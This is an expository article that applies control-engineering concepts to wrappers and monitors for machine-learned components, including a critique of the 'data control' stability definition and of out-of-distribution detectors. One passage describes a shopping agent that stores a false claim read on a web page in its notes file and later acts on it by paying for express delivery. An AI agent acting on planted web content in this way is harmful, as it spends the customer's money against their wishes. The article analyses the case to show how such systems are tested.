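# Feed-forward and feedback safety architectures for machine-learned systems

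## How feed-forward, feedback and observers work

Control engineering is the practice of making machines behave as intended while their surroundings and their own parts change. Its everyday products include thermostats, cruise control and aircraft autopilots. Engineers act in advance against known disturbances, correct the errors they measure, and estimate quantities that no sensor measures. When they have equations for the machine, they can often also prove that it will stay within limits.

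Many machines now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that steers a car or a language model that places orders in a web shop. These components are hard to verify by examining their internals, so researchers have proposed leaving them unchanged and adding a wrapper, a separate mechanism that checks, corrects or replaces their inputs or outputs. Many wrapper designs come from control engineering and rely on assumptions that we can see in an example small enough to work out by hand.

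### A car on a hill

This section uses cruise control as its example, as does Bernhardsson's (2020) Lund University lecture, *Introduction to Control*. The driver sets a speed, and the controller adjusts the throttle to hold it on a sloping road.

The car is the *plant*, the system under control. Its *state* is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines how it will behave. For a car holding its speed on a straight road, the state is little more than its current speed; for a car keeping to a lane, it also includes position and heading. A *disturbance* is an outside influence on the plant that the controller does not choose, here the slope. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates disturbances from measurement noise, which corrupts the sensor's reading, and from model uncertainty, the gap between the engineer's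 description and the real mechanism. All three can look the same to the driver, but each needs a different remedy.

An *explicit model* is a set of written equations that predict the next state from the current state and input. In its general form, with x for the state, u for the input, y for the measurement and k counting time steps, it reads

x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k)) + w(k),  y(k) = h(x(k)) + ε(k),

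where w stands for disturbances and ε for measurement noise.

*Feed-forward* computes an action from a known target or a measured disturbance before any error appears. Bernhardsson describes it as making a plan and executing it. *Feedback* computes an action from the measured difference between what the driver wanted and what happened. *Overview of the Field*, a survey chapter on control, uses a working definition in which a controlled system has *stability* when bounded disturbances produce only bounded errors. Stability is a weaker property than safety. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that reliably converges on its goal but passes through an obstacle on the way.

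### The arithmetic of feed-forward and feedback

Let the car's speed in metres per second be

y = g·u + d,

where u is the throttle setting, d is the effect of the hill and g, the gain, is the speed that each unit of throttle adds. The target is 20 and the hill takes off 5, so d = −5. The engineer measured the gain on an empty car and found it to be 1. Today the car is towing a trailer, and the true gain is 0.8.

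With feed-forward alone and the hill marked on a map, the controller solves 20 = 1·u − 5 and sets u = 25. The real car reaches 0.8·25 − 5 = 15, an error of 5. In general the error is (20 − d)·(1 − g/ĝ), where g is the true gain and ĝ the assumed one, so if g is 20% below ĝ, the error is 20% of (20 − d). If the true gain were more than twice the assumed one, feed-forward would produce a larger error than leaving the throttle shut. If the map omitted the hill, the controller would set u = 20, the car would reach 11, and the error would grow to 9. NPTEL's *Other control strategies*, a unit from an Indian online engineering course, compares feed-forward with feedback and lists a measurement of every disturbance that matters and a nearly perfect model as requirements for feed-forward.

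A feedback controller can do without the map and the model and set the throttle in proportion to the error, u = K·(20 − y), here with K = 9. Substituting this into the plant equation gives an error of 25/(1 + 0.8·9) = 25/8.2, or 3.05. If the plant's gain had been 1 instead of 0.8, the error would have been 2.5. The trailer therefore reduces the speed by about half a metre per second under feedback, compared with 5 metres per second under feed-forward. This illustrates why UC Santa Barbara's course slides, *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, list among the merits of feedback that it needs minimal knowledge of the process and no mathematical model.

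Some error remains because the controller opens the throttle only in proportion to the error. The car needs a throttle of about 27 to hold 17 metres per second on this hill, but at zero error the throttle would be shut. *Physical AI* makes the same point with a robot climbing a slope and gives the standard solution, integral action, in which the controller adds up past errors and keeps raising its command as long as any error persists.

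With feed-forward and feedback together, u = 25 + 9·(20 − y), and the error falls to 5/8.2 = 0.61. The two reductions multiply because feed-forward leaves a fifth of the original 25 and feedback divides what remains by 8.2, whether it came from the hill, the trailer or an unexpected headwind. *Physical AI* describes capable robots as combining the two, with a model that predicts the torques for a motion and feedback that corrects what the prediction missed.

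Feedback also makes the controller vulnerable to sensor errors. If the speedometer reads 1 metre per second too high, the same algebra shows that the car will travel 7.2/8.2 = 0.88 metres per second slower than it otherwise would. Raising K reduces the effect of the hill but increases the effect of the speedometer error. According to the monograph, feedback redistributes the system's sensitivity to uncertainty without removing the uncertainty itself.

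### What delay does

So far the correction has acted instantly. Suppose instead that the measurement arrives one step late, so that the throttle at each step responds to the previous step's error. With feed-forward still supplying its 25, the error obeys

e(k+1) = 5 − 0.8·K·e(k).

The table applies this equation step by step, starting from the error of 5 that remains after feed-forward. The last column shows integral action instead of proportional feedback. At every step, the controller adds the latest error to the throttle setting, which reduces the error to a fifth of its previous value.

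| Step | K = 9 | K = 1 | Integral action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | −31 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 228 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1,638 | 1.64 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 11,799 | 3.69 | 0.008 |
| Long run | diverges | 2.78 | 0 |

An error of −1,638 implies a speed of 1,658 metres per second, which no car can reach. A real car would lurch between full throttle and none. In the K = 9 column, the resting point is still an error of 0.61, which satisfies the equation, but the loop never reaches it because each late correction overshoots by a factor of 7.2.

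The error settles only if 0.8·K is less than 1, so K must stay below 1.25. At that limit the remaining error is 2.5. With one step of delay, proportional feedback can at best halve the error, whereas without the delay it cut the error eightfold. Integral action does much better in this example, though it too diverges if the controller adds more than 2.5 times the error at each step. When the throttle is already fully open, the sum of past errors keeps growing without affecting the car, then causes a large overshoot at the top of the hill. To prevent this, engineers add a rule that stops the summing.

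In the equation, feed-forward determines the constant 5 and feedback determines the multiplier. Bad feed-forward can make the constant large but cannot make the error grow from step to step, which is why NPTEL's comparison credits it with not affecting stability. Feedback can make the error grow, and *Overview of the Field* warns that feedback can lead to catastrophic failure if engineers do not manage the uncertainty properly.

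An engineer can run a feedback controller without a model, but showing in advance that it is stable requires knowing the delay and at least an upper bound on g. With K = 1 and one step of delay, the loop is stable for the car with the trailer but would diverge for any car whose gain exceeded 1. Knowing the plant also helps to compensate for delay. According to the same chapter, a good thermostat switches the heating off slightly before the room reaches its set temperature, because the heater and the sensor both lag. This small prediction depends on knowing how the room behaves.

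Feed-forward also has a timing limit. If the throttle takes longer to affect the car than the hill does, the controller could cancel the hill's effect perfectly only by measuring the hill before the car reaches it. NPTEL calls such a controller physically unrealizable.

Telephone engineers met all of this in hardware in the 1920s. Long-distance lines needed many amplifiers in a row, and the distortion from their vacuum tubes accumulated. Harold Black, an engineer at what became Bell Labs, first built a feed-forward amplifier. *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier* (Kline, 1993) describes how it scaled the output down to the size of the input, subtracted one from the other to isolate the distortion, and used a second amplifier to cancel it. The subtraction had to be precise, and Black could not keep it precise. According to IEEE Cincinnati's *Scanning the Past*, the device did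 fairly well in the laboratory but needed frequent adjustment of the tubes' current and voltage. In August 1927, on the ferry to work, Black thought of feeding part of the output back into the input with its sign reversed. This reduced the amplification, but the remaining gain depended on stable passive parts and hardly at all on the tubes.

Then the new amplifiers began to "sing", or oscillate, much as the car does at K = 9. Black devised a cautious design rule to prevent this. Harry Nyquist, a physicist at AT&T, thought the rule too strict and in 1932 published a mathematical test for whether a feedback amplifier is stable. Engineers could use the test to work out how far they could safely go beyond Black's rule, because they could describe their circuits mathematically.

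### Observers

Feedback relies on measurement, but often no sensor measures the quantity that matters. Suppose the cruise controller has lost its map and has only the speedometer. It could still estimate the slope by comparing the car's expected speed with its actual speed. If the car should be doing 20 at this throttle but is doing 15, something is slowing it by 5. An *observer* is an algorithm that does this systematically, estimating unmeasured quantities from a system's inputs and outputs.

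The standard form, which engineers call the Luenberger observer, is a copy of the model that runs alongside the plant, receives the same input, and takes a correction from the measured output error:

x̂(k+1) = A·x̂(k) + B·u(k) + L·(y(k) − C·x̂(k)).

Here x̂ is the estimate of the state. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B how the input affects it, and C which part of it the sensors measure. The first two terms predict the next state. The bracket is the difference between the actual reading and the reading the copy predicts, and L, which the designer chooses, sets how strongly that difference shifts each part of the estimate.

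For the car, let the state be the speed v and the hill's effect d, with the speed responding one step late and the hill staying constant:

v(k+1) = g·u(k) + d(k),  d(k+1) = d(k).

Then A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 1), B is the column (g, 0), C is the row (1, 0), and a convenient L is the column (1, 1). Suppose the throttle is at 25 and the car is going 15 on the hill. The observer starts by assuming a flat road, so its estimated speed is 0.8·25 = 20 and its estimated hill is 0. The output error is 15 − 20 = −5. One step later, the estimated speed is 20 + 0 − 5 = 15 and the estimated hill is 0 − 5 = −5. Both estimates are now correct, though the observer used only the speedometer reading and the throttle setting.

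Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's shows that the estimation error at each step is A − L·C times the previous step's error. A designer who knows A and C can therefore choose L so that the error shrinks to zero. With the L above, any starting error vanishes within two steps. This holds only if the plant follows A, B and C.

If the observer instead uses the old gain of 1, it starts from a speed of 25, the output error is −10, and after one step it estimates a speed of 15 and a hill of −10. From then on, its predicted speed matches the speedometer exactly and the correction term is zero, but its estimated hill is twice as steep as the real one. The measurements at that throttle setting do not reveal the mistake. If the controller uses this estimate in its feed-forward calculation, the speed still converges to exactly 20, because the estimate combines the effects of the hill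 and the trailer and the controller compensates for their sum. But the estimate stays wrong for anyone who needs the slope itself.

Even with a perfect model, an observer cannot estimate some quantities. A system is *observable* if the history of its inputs and outputs is enough to recover its state. If a constant headwind and a constant slope both slow the car, the speedometer shows only their combined effect. No choice of L can separate them, so the designer has to add a sensor. *Physical AI* describes the same limit in robots, where no amount of model complexity can recover a contact that the measurements do not show.

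Much of the work in designing an observer is choosing L. A larger L makes the estimate follow the sensor more closely, including its noise, and rely less on the model. The Kalman filter, the best-known observer, calculates L from the statistics of the noise. If the model is linear and the noise has zero mean, known variance and no correlation over time, the filter has the smallest mean squared error of any linear estimator. Moving horizon estimation instead refits its estimate to a window of recent measurements at every step.

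In *model predictive control*, the controller uses an explicit model at each step to predict, from the latest state estimate, the results of many possible input sequences over a fixed horizon. It finds the sequence that minimizes its objective function while respecting every limit, applies only the first input, and starts again from the next estimate. A car controlled this way could open the throttle before the hill and never plan a setting beyond what the engine can deliver. The method's guarantees are strong but conditional. *Physical AI* lists what the usual proof of stability requires, including a feasible problem at the start and a known set of end states from which a simple backup controller can carry on within the limits. The proof applies to the model, so when the real plant differs, designers have to leave a margin for the mismatch, which grows along the horizon. Predictive safety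 filters and the usual filters based on barrier functions also depend on the model's accuracy.

### Explicit and implicit models

All the proofs above start from an explicit mathematical model of the plant. For a car, an amplifier or a robot arm, engineers take the form of the equations from physics and measure a few parameters by experiment. A neural network trained on the same plant may predict its behaviour just as well, but it has no A, B or C matrices to read off.

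*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a move from mathematically explicit systems, such as differential equations, to implicit ones based on data. One of its examples is a mass on a spring with a damper. In the equation, the spring's stiffness is a single constant. If an engineer installs a stiffer spring, they measure the new constant and leave the rest of the equation unchanged. In a network trained on the same motion, the stiffness is part of the overall learned mapping, and no particular weight represents it. Accounting for the stiffer spring then means training the network further on new data, which changes its weights.

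Their other example is the pair of equations for predators and prey, which has four parameters: the prey's rate of reproduction, the rate at which predators eat them, and the predators' own rates of death and reproduction. A recurrent network, one with an internal memory, can learn to predict the two populations. Ullrich and colleagues postulate that its parameters then contain the meaning of the four rates and more, since the network must also learn the structure that is explicit in the equations. This is unproven, and even if it is true, it doesn't show how to recover the rates from the network. An engineer can find out what happens when the prey breed twice as fast by changing one number in the equations, but the network has no single number for that rate.

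A neural network is a set of equations with known weights, so an engineer can differentiate one that predicts the next state and obtain something like A and B at any chosen point. Engineers routinely linearise nonlinear physical models around an operating point in the same way. But these matrices describe the network only near the chosen point, and the matrices a small step away may be quite different. They also describe the network rather than the plant, so the engineer still needs a bound on the gap between the two, like the one that the upper limit on g provided for the car. Low error on test data does not provide such a bound. *Physical AI* sets a similar requirement for learned stability certificates, whose conditions must hold throughout a stated region and not only at the points sampled in training.

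The state can also be hard to define or check. The car's state had two entries, each with a name and a unit. Where sensors give only a partial view, or the true state is too complicated to write down, designers often have a network compress the observations into a latent state, a learned list of numbers useful for prediction. Those numbers need not correspond to speed, slope or anything else a person could measure separately, so there may be nothing to check the estimate against. For a language model working in a web shop, it is not even clear what the state x should include.

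## Describing a learned system in control engineering terms

Control engineers define a property such as stability once, in general terms, and then work out what it means for an amplifier, a car or an aircraft. In a 2025 article, Ullrich and colleagues propose a similar approach called *data control*, a set of system classes and properties meant to fit any learned component, whatever its architecture or task. The name reverses *data-driven control*, which uses machine learning to build better controllers, because data control would use control theory to analyse machine-learned systems.

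### A distribution in place of equations

An engineer can observe a component's inputs and outputs even without written equations. Ullrich and colleagues therefore describe a component by P(Y|X), the probability of each output Y given the input X, which requires no access to the weights. For a network that predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, X is the recent camera footage and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each possible position.

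The relationship between input and output can itself change. The authors' example is a car's yaw rate, the speed at which it turns about its vertical axis. Near the limit of the tyres' grip, the same steering produces a different turn from the one it produces in ordinary driving. They write this as

dP(Y|X)/dt = F(inputs, causes, hidden variables, confounders, interventions, context, task, environment, t).

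This resembles the differential equations of control theory, but F has no specified form, so nobody can use it to make predictions. It works as a checklist, and a developer who goes through it has to document which influences they assume will stay constant.

The symbol P(Y|X) also has two meanings. In the equation above, it stands for the real-world relationship that the component is supposed to learn. In the system classes that follow, it stands for the component's own behaviour. Tyre wear changes the real-world relationship but not the behaviour of a network with fixed weights. The difference between the two is the model error, which the engineer has to bound.

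### Static, non-stationary and dynamic components

A component is *static* if its input-output relationship never changes:

P(Y|X)ₜ₊₁ = P(Y|X)ₜ.

One example is YOLO, a widely used object detector, which treats a given image the same way today and tomorrow.

A component is *non-stationary* if the relationship changes with the current input but the component has no internal memory:

P(Y|X)ₜ = f(Xₜ).

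The paper puts transformers, the architecture behind most language models, here along with conditional neural processes. These are networks that receive a set of worked examples with each question and adapt their answer to the examples.

A *dynamic* component has a memory h, which each input updates and which shapes later behaviour:

P(Y|X)ₜ₊₁ = f(P(Y|X)ₜ, hₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, Xₜ).

Social LSTM, which predicts how people will move through a crowd, is dynamic because the hidden states of its recurrent networks carry information from one moment to the next.

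The classes matter mainly for testing. An engineer can test a static or non-stationary component by giving it chosen inputs one at a time. A dynamic component's response to an input may depend on earlier inputs, so its tests must also cover input histories. The class also affects the choice of monitor. A monitor can reasonably treat any shift in a static detector's input-output relationship as a fault, but the same rule would cause false alarms with a component that is supposed to adapt to its context.

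Whether a transformer with fixed weights is static or non-stationary depends on how the analyst defines X in the formulas. If X is the complete input, the transformer is static, because the same input always produces the same distribution. It is non-stationary only if the analyst splits the input into a question, such as where a cyclist will go next, and a context, such as the road layout, and examines how the answer to one question varies with the context. Conditional neural processes have this split built in, but for most other transformers the analyst has to choose one.

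### Does a transformer have a memory?

Transformers use attention, a mechanism that weighs the parts of an input against each other. Ullrich and colleagues point out that ordinary attention has no store that the network can read and write, and carries no hidden state from one input sequence to the next. Earlier use therefore has no effect on later use. They classify a variant with a writable store, neural attention memory, as potentially dynamic, and conclude that engineers should classify specific architectures rather than whole families. But they also list autoregressive models, which predict each item in a sequence from earlier ones, among the systems with memory, and most language models are autoregressive transformers.

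For a single call that starts from a blank context, their argument holds. Text generation is harder to classify, because a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using all the text so far at each step. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, proved that this process has an exact internal state. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the network's intermediate results for earlier tokens don't change when a new one is added. The software stores some of these results, called keys and values, in a cache. As long as the text fits in the model's context window, the cache and the newest token are enough to compute the next cache and the probabilities for the next token. The cache update has the same form as the equation for h above. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) and *LLMs as High-Dimensional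 Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) also treat the cache as the model's state.

Whether the network has memory depends on where the system boundary is drawn. It has no memory if the whole text counts as the input, because it can recompute everything in the cache from that text, but it has a state if only the newest token counts as the input.

The boundary matters in practice for an agent that keeps notes. Suppose a shopping agent saves notes to a file and reads them at the start of every session. On Monday it reads a false statement on a web page, that the customer always wants express delivery, and writes it down. On Tuesday the customer repeats last week's order word for word, and the agent pays for express delivery. The network and the file together form a dynamic system, with the file as h, even though the network has not changed and each call to it is memoryless,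 as described by Ullrich and colleagues. Their update rule needs a small extension, because the file's next contents depend on what the agent writes as well as what it reads. Their definition excludes stored data that has no influence on later behaviour, such as a log the agent never rereads. Testing the network on isolated orders, without the file, would not reveal the problem.

An agent that reads its own earlier output has dynamics even if it saves nothing to a file. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) gave a small language model the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" and fed each answer back in as the next input, 50 times. When the instruction was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping its meaning, successive versions had similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the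 original settled near 0.75. When the instruction was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea, successive versions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and no stable cluster of meanings formed. Both loops used the same model, so an engineer could not have predicted which would settle from the class of network alone. The experiment shows that the instruction can matter this much, but because it used one starting sentence and one model, it does not show how often this happens.

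### Robustness and sensitivity

Ullrich and colleagues define three properties that a developer could specify in advance and check later. They want these to supplement performance scores, which can stay the same while a component's behaviour changes.

*Circumstance robustness* means that certain influences make no difference. The developer lists the influences and a permitted range for each. For any two circumstances γ₁ and γ₂ within those ranges, the component must satisfy

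P_γ₁(Y|X) = P_γ₂(Y|X).

One example from driving is an object detector that should be robust to sensor noise. If the specification allows noise up to some level, the detector must assign the same probabilities to the same objects at every noise level up to that limit.

The definition is useful only if X is the scene in front of the camera, and testing it then requires recordings or simulations of the same scene at different noise levels. If X is the image that reaches the network, any detector with fixed weights satisfies the definition automatically, because noise changes the image but not how the network processes it. The definition also requires exact equality, but a real detector's confidence will usually shift a little with noise, so a usable version would need a tolerance.

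*Circumstance sensitivity* means that other influences do make a difference, and by the right amount. To measure the difference, the authors use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the first puts probability where the second puts little. For an influence λ, the developer chooses a threshold τ, a response ratio α and a tolerance ε. Whenever two values of λ differ by δ, with δ greater than τ, the divergence between the two resulting output distributions must satisfy

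(α − ε)·δ/τ < D_KL < (α + ε)·δ/τ.

A trajectory planner should respond to the position of a child on the pavement. In this example, τ is half a metre, α is 0.2 and ε is 0.05. If the child stands 1 metre closer to the road, δ/τ is 2 and the divergence must lie between 0.3 and 0.5. If the child stands 2 metres closer, the divergence must lie between 0.6 and 1.0.

This formula would reject some sensible planners. Suppose the planner outputs a Gaussian distribution over the car's position in the lane, with a fixed spread, and the mean moves away from the child in proportion to how far the child has moved. The divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. If the divergence is 0.4 when the child has moved 1 metre, it is 1.6 at 2 metres, well outside the permitted band. The formula would also accept some dangerous planners, because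 the divergence measures how much the plan changed but not the direction. A planner that steered towards the child would get the same score as one that steered away by the same distance.

Many planners output a single trajectory without probabilities. The divergence between two different trajectories, each treated as certain, is infinite, so the definition does not apply to these planners unless the developer first adds some spread to the output.

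### The stability condition

The third property, *dynamics stability*, applies only to components with memory. Here the authors depart from machine-learning researchers who use "stability" for a model's insensitivity to changes in its data. They reserve the word for behaviour over time, as control engineers do. Let D[t] be the divergence between the component's output distributions at successive steps:

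D[t] = D_KL(P(Y|X)ₜ ‖ P(Y|X)ₜ₋₁).

The component is stable if, except at the moments when circumstances change,

D[t+1] − D[t] ≤ 0.

One example from driving is a motion predictor that uses memory to track road users it cannot see. When a van hides a pedestrian, the prediction may jump, but after that it should change less with each step.

The inequality is modelled on a method of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. An engineer looks for a function V of the system's state that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If V never increases, the system stays near the resting point when it starts near enough. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the resting point, the system also converges to that point, under standard conditions. Ullrich and colleagues argue that D can serve as V because it is never negative. But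 D compares two successive outputs, so it measures how fast the output is moving, not how far it is from rest. For example, the speed of a car travelling at a constant 20 metres per second never increases, but the car does not settle at any point.

The same thing can happen with the hidden pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian is standing still behind the van, and the predictor outputs a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre whose mean moves another metre down the street at every step. Then D is 1²/2 = 0.5 at every step, so D[t+1] − D[t] is always zero. The predictor therefore meets the condition, even though after 100 steps it places the pedestrian 100 metres away.

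The definition still fails if it requires D to always shrink rather than never grow. If the mean moves by 1 metre, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, D shrinks towards zero at every step, but the total distance moved grows without limit. The table shows the distance in metres from the true position for three predictors that all satisfy the published condition.

| Steps | Equal moves | Moves of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | Each move half the last |
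|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.79 | 2.00 |

Only the last predictor settles. Requiring D to shrink by at least a fixed factor at every step does guarantee settling, because the moves then add up to a finite total. This holds for non-Gaussian distributions too, by Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be when their divergence is small. The predictor in the last column meets this requirement but settles 2 metres from where the pedestrian is standing. The published condition also excludes some components that do settle. For example, a predictor that reacts slowly at first, with moves of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and then ever smaller amounts, fails at the second step because its move is larger than the first.

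Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, prove convergence under stronger assumptions. They study an AI agent inside a control loop, with its memory as part of the state, and require a Lyapunov function that falls at a rate of at least γ times its current value while the agent's settings stay fixed. Changing the controller's parameters, revising goals, waiting for tools and switching between controllers each reduce this decay rate. If the remaining rate is high enough, the whole state converges exponentially. In a simulation with two state variables, no delay and no adaptation, the theory required an average of at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the system was stable down to about 1.2 seconds. The simulated system had known equations, but Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the necessary bounds may be hard to verify when a language model makes the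 decisions.

Tacheny is more sceptical about applying such theorems to text. They rest on conditions that nobody can verify for a loop of prompts and answers, such as a limit on how much a small change in the input can alter the output. Tacheny keeps the vocabulary of trajectories and attractors but defines each term by measurement. The measurements include similarity to both the starting text and the previous version, so they would reveal the steady drift that D misses.

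### Where the comparison with a controller fails

In the cruise-control example, the controller set the throttle, which changed the speed that the controller measured next. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, receives a series of camera frames and cannot make the next one easier to interpret. Ullrich and colleagues concede this difference, writing that controllers exist to influence a process while AI systems are mostly exposed to their environment.

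This makes it awkward to find a counterpart for the control input u. The paper uses *interventions*, which are deliberate changes in the world, such as a traffic light turning red and altering how the surrounding cars will move. But an engineer selects u to reach a desired state, whereas interventions usually just happen to the learned component, which makes them seem more like disturbances. The paper does not classify them that way because a system should withstand disturbances, and a car should respond to a red light. It counts only hidden variables, confounders and interventions that nobody knows about as disturbances.

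The difference limits what feedback can do, because feedback needs an input that changes the measured quantity. An engineer can correct a detector's output or withhold a bad image, but neither action changes the street. The difference is much smaller for components that act. A planner that brakes affects the next camera frame, and an agent that clicks "buy" affects the next web page. Eslami and Yu start from such cases and rank agents on five levels, from those that execute a fixed control law to those that can rewrite their own objectives while running.

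Ullrich and colleagues also propose additions to learned components, and they call the links to control engineering figurative. They compare one scheme, which replaces suspect inputs, to a feed-forward controller, and another, which monitors inputs and outputs, to an observer. The monitoring scheme has no equivalent of the matrices A and C, so there is no proof that its estimates approach the true values. The article does not evaluate these concepts. Its driving examples describe tasks for which robustness, sensitivity or stability would be useful, but Ullrich and colleagues did not measure these properties in any detector, predictor or planner and leave that to future research.

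### A general vocabulary or methods for one system

One argument for general definitions is that most existing safety methods suit one architecture or application, and new architectures keep appearing, so a method can become obsolete along with the system it was made for. General definitions would let a regulator ask the same questions about a detector, a predictor and a planner. They would also require developers to state which circumstances they assume, and engineers could later use those statements to monitor the deployed system or withdraw its approval. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) similarly argues that formal optimal control theory should be central to AI alignment research, where present methods often do not generalise and few researchers study how to make them work together.

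Specific methods produce results an engineer can use. The limit of 1.25 on the cruise controller's K came from knowing the car's gain and the delay, and could not have been derived from general vocabulary. Pakniyat could prove that the cache is an exact state because the proof follows the transformer's operations one by one. Pakniyat's argument about correctness also needs specific information. If every new claim in an error-free text has at least a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of 100 correct claims in a row is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The formula applies to any model, but the 1% is illustrative. The real figure depends on the model, the task and the way of choosing tokens, and Pakniyat leaves measuring it to future work.

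The definitions in data control have the same structure. They require a developer to supply ranges, thresholds and tolerances, which the developer can get only by studying the particular system. They are still useful as a template for a specification, and the robustness and sensitivity definitions seem repairable for this purpose. The stability definition needs replacing, because a component can satisfy it and still drift without limit.

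Few responses seem to have been published so far. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) briefly mentions data control as a complementary perspective on safety assurance and adds that many research questions about AI safety remain open. Two of its four authors, Lars Ullrich and Knut Graichen, also wrote the original proposal. Pakniyat's framework for language models partly overlaps with the proposal but does not cite it.

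## Feed-forward protection: checking and replacing inputs

A wrapper can check a learned component's inputs and act before the component makes an error. One of the additions that Ullrich and colleagues propose as part of data control also replaces a bad input with a usable one. They compare this scheme to a feed-forward controller.

### Replacing a bad input

One example is a self-driving car that loses perception on a motorway. The trajectory planner, which chooses the car's path for the next few seconds, then has no usable data about the traffic. Supervising software could switch to a redundant planner, but that doesn't help if both planners depend on the same sensors. It could also assume there are obstacles on every side, but then the car would make an emergency stop every time it lost perception, and other drivers could not predict what it would do. A human driver who is blinded for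 a moment remembers where the other cars were, considers what they might do next and adapts.

The wrapper imitates that driver in five steps.

1. A buffer stores recent inputs. On the motorway it holds the traffic scene up to the moment when perception failed.
2. A detector compares the current input with the data that developers used to build the component. If the input is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the training data, the remaining steps follow. Otherwise the input passes through unchanged.
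3. A "hazard case imaginator" projects the buffered scene into the future, using a database of foreseeable hazards. It leaves out oncoming traffic and junctions, which make no sense on a motorway, and adds vehicles that might appear nearby while overtaking or merging.
4. A probability evaluator estimates how likely each imagined scene is by comparing it with the training, validation and test data.
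5. A selector multiplies each probability by the severity of the outcome, ranks the scenes and feeds one or more of the riskiest to the planner in place of the missing input.

The planner then plans a stop that suits a plausible scene. The wrapper also keeps the rejected inputs so developers can extend the training data.

The ranking is sensitive to errors in the probabilities. Suppose the evaluator assigns a 5% chance to an overtaking car cutting in, with a severity of 10, and a 0.2% chance to a stationary queue ahead, with a severity of 100. The risks are 0.5 and 0.2, so the selector puts the overtaking car first. If the true chance of a queue is 0.6%, its risk is 0.6 and the queue should come first.

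Training data are also a poor source for such probabilities. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, recommends that developers collect data to cover every scenario, including risky ones. That is sensible for training a planner, but rare hazards then appear more often in the data than on the road.

The buffered scene also goes out of date quickly. If a nearby car starts braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared just as perception fails, after three seconds it will be 13.5 metres behind the position predicted from its last known speed. The scheme therefore suits a short stop better than continued driving.

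### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The last three steps run only if the detector raises an alarm. Many detectors compute a score from the internal values or outputs of a network that already performs another task, such as classifying images.

One family of detectors uses the network's *features*, the list of numbers that it computes just before its output. Developers record the average μ and the covariance Σ of the features f over the training data, and then score each new input by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

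d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

Some detectors use the distance from the average, measured in units of the usual spread in each direction. Others use the network's uncertainty and raise an alarm when its most probable answer has a low probability. A third approach trains a generative model on the inputs themselves and flags those to which the model assigns a low probability.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unusual than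 a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Uncertainty is also unreliable, because a familiar picture can be ambiguous and a network can confidently misclassify an unfamiliar one. Generative models sometimes assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

The same paper also reports a classifier trained on features from both familiar and unfamiliar data, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar data in advance. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the two on the harder datasets, so no other method using those features could have. Keeping only the most informative directions in the features improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset worsened detection of others. An engineer can therefore tune a detector to a hazard they have examples of, but this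 helps little with hazards nobody has thought of.

This criticism matters most when unfamiliar inputs closely resemble familiar ones. Sudden black frames from a camera should be much easier to detect than a dog among cats, so the motorway example is one of the easier cases. Dietterich calls AI methods for anomaly detection mature and credits deep learning with major improvements, but warns that no method can guarantee that it will detect all novelty.

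Some detectors look ahead to gain time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes one for an autonomous ship. A generative model predicts the ship's next state, and a second network checks whether that state would be out-of-distribution. The review treats such detection as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the flow of data, the model's response time and its outputs.

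### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is hazardous, and the detector flags 95% of hazardous inputs and 1% of harmless ones. Of a million inputs, 100 are hazardous, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. So 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106.

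In general, if p is the share of hazardous inputs, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

p·D / (p·D + (1 − p)·F).

When p is small, F matters far more than D, as the table shows for the same 1 in 10,000.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1 in 106 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1 in 12 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 1 in 2 |

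A car that checks ten images a second with a 1% false-alarm rate would have a false alarm about every ten seconds, and would be unusable if it braked each time.

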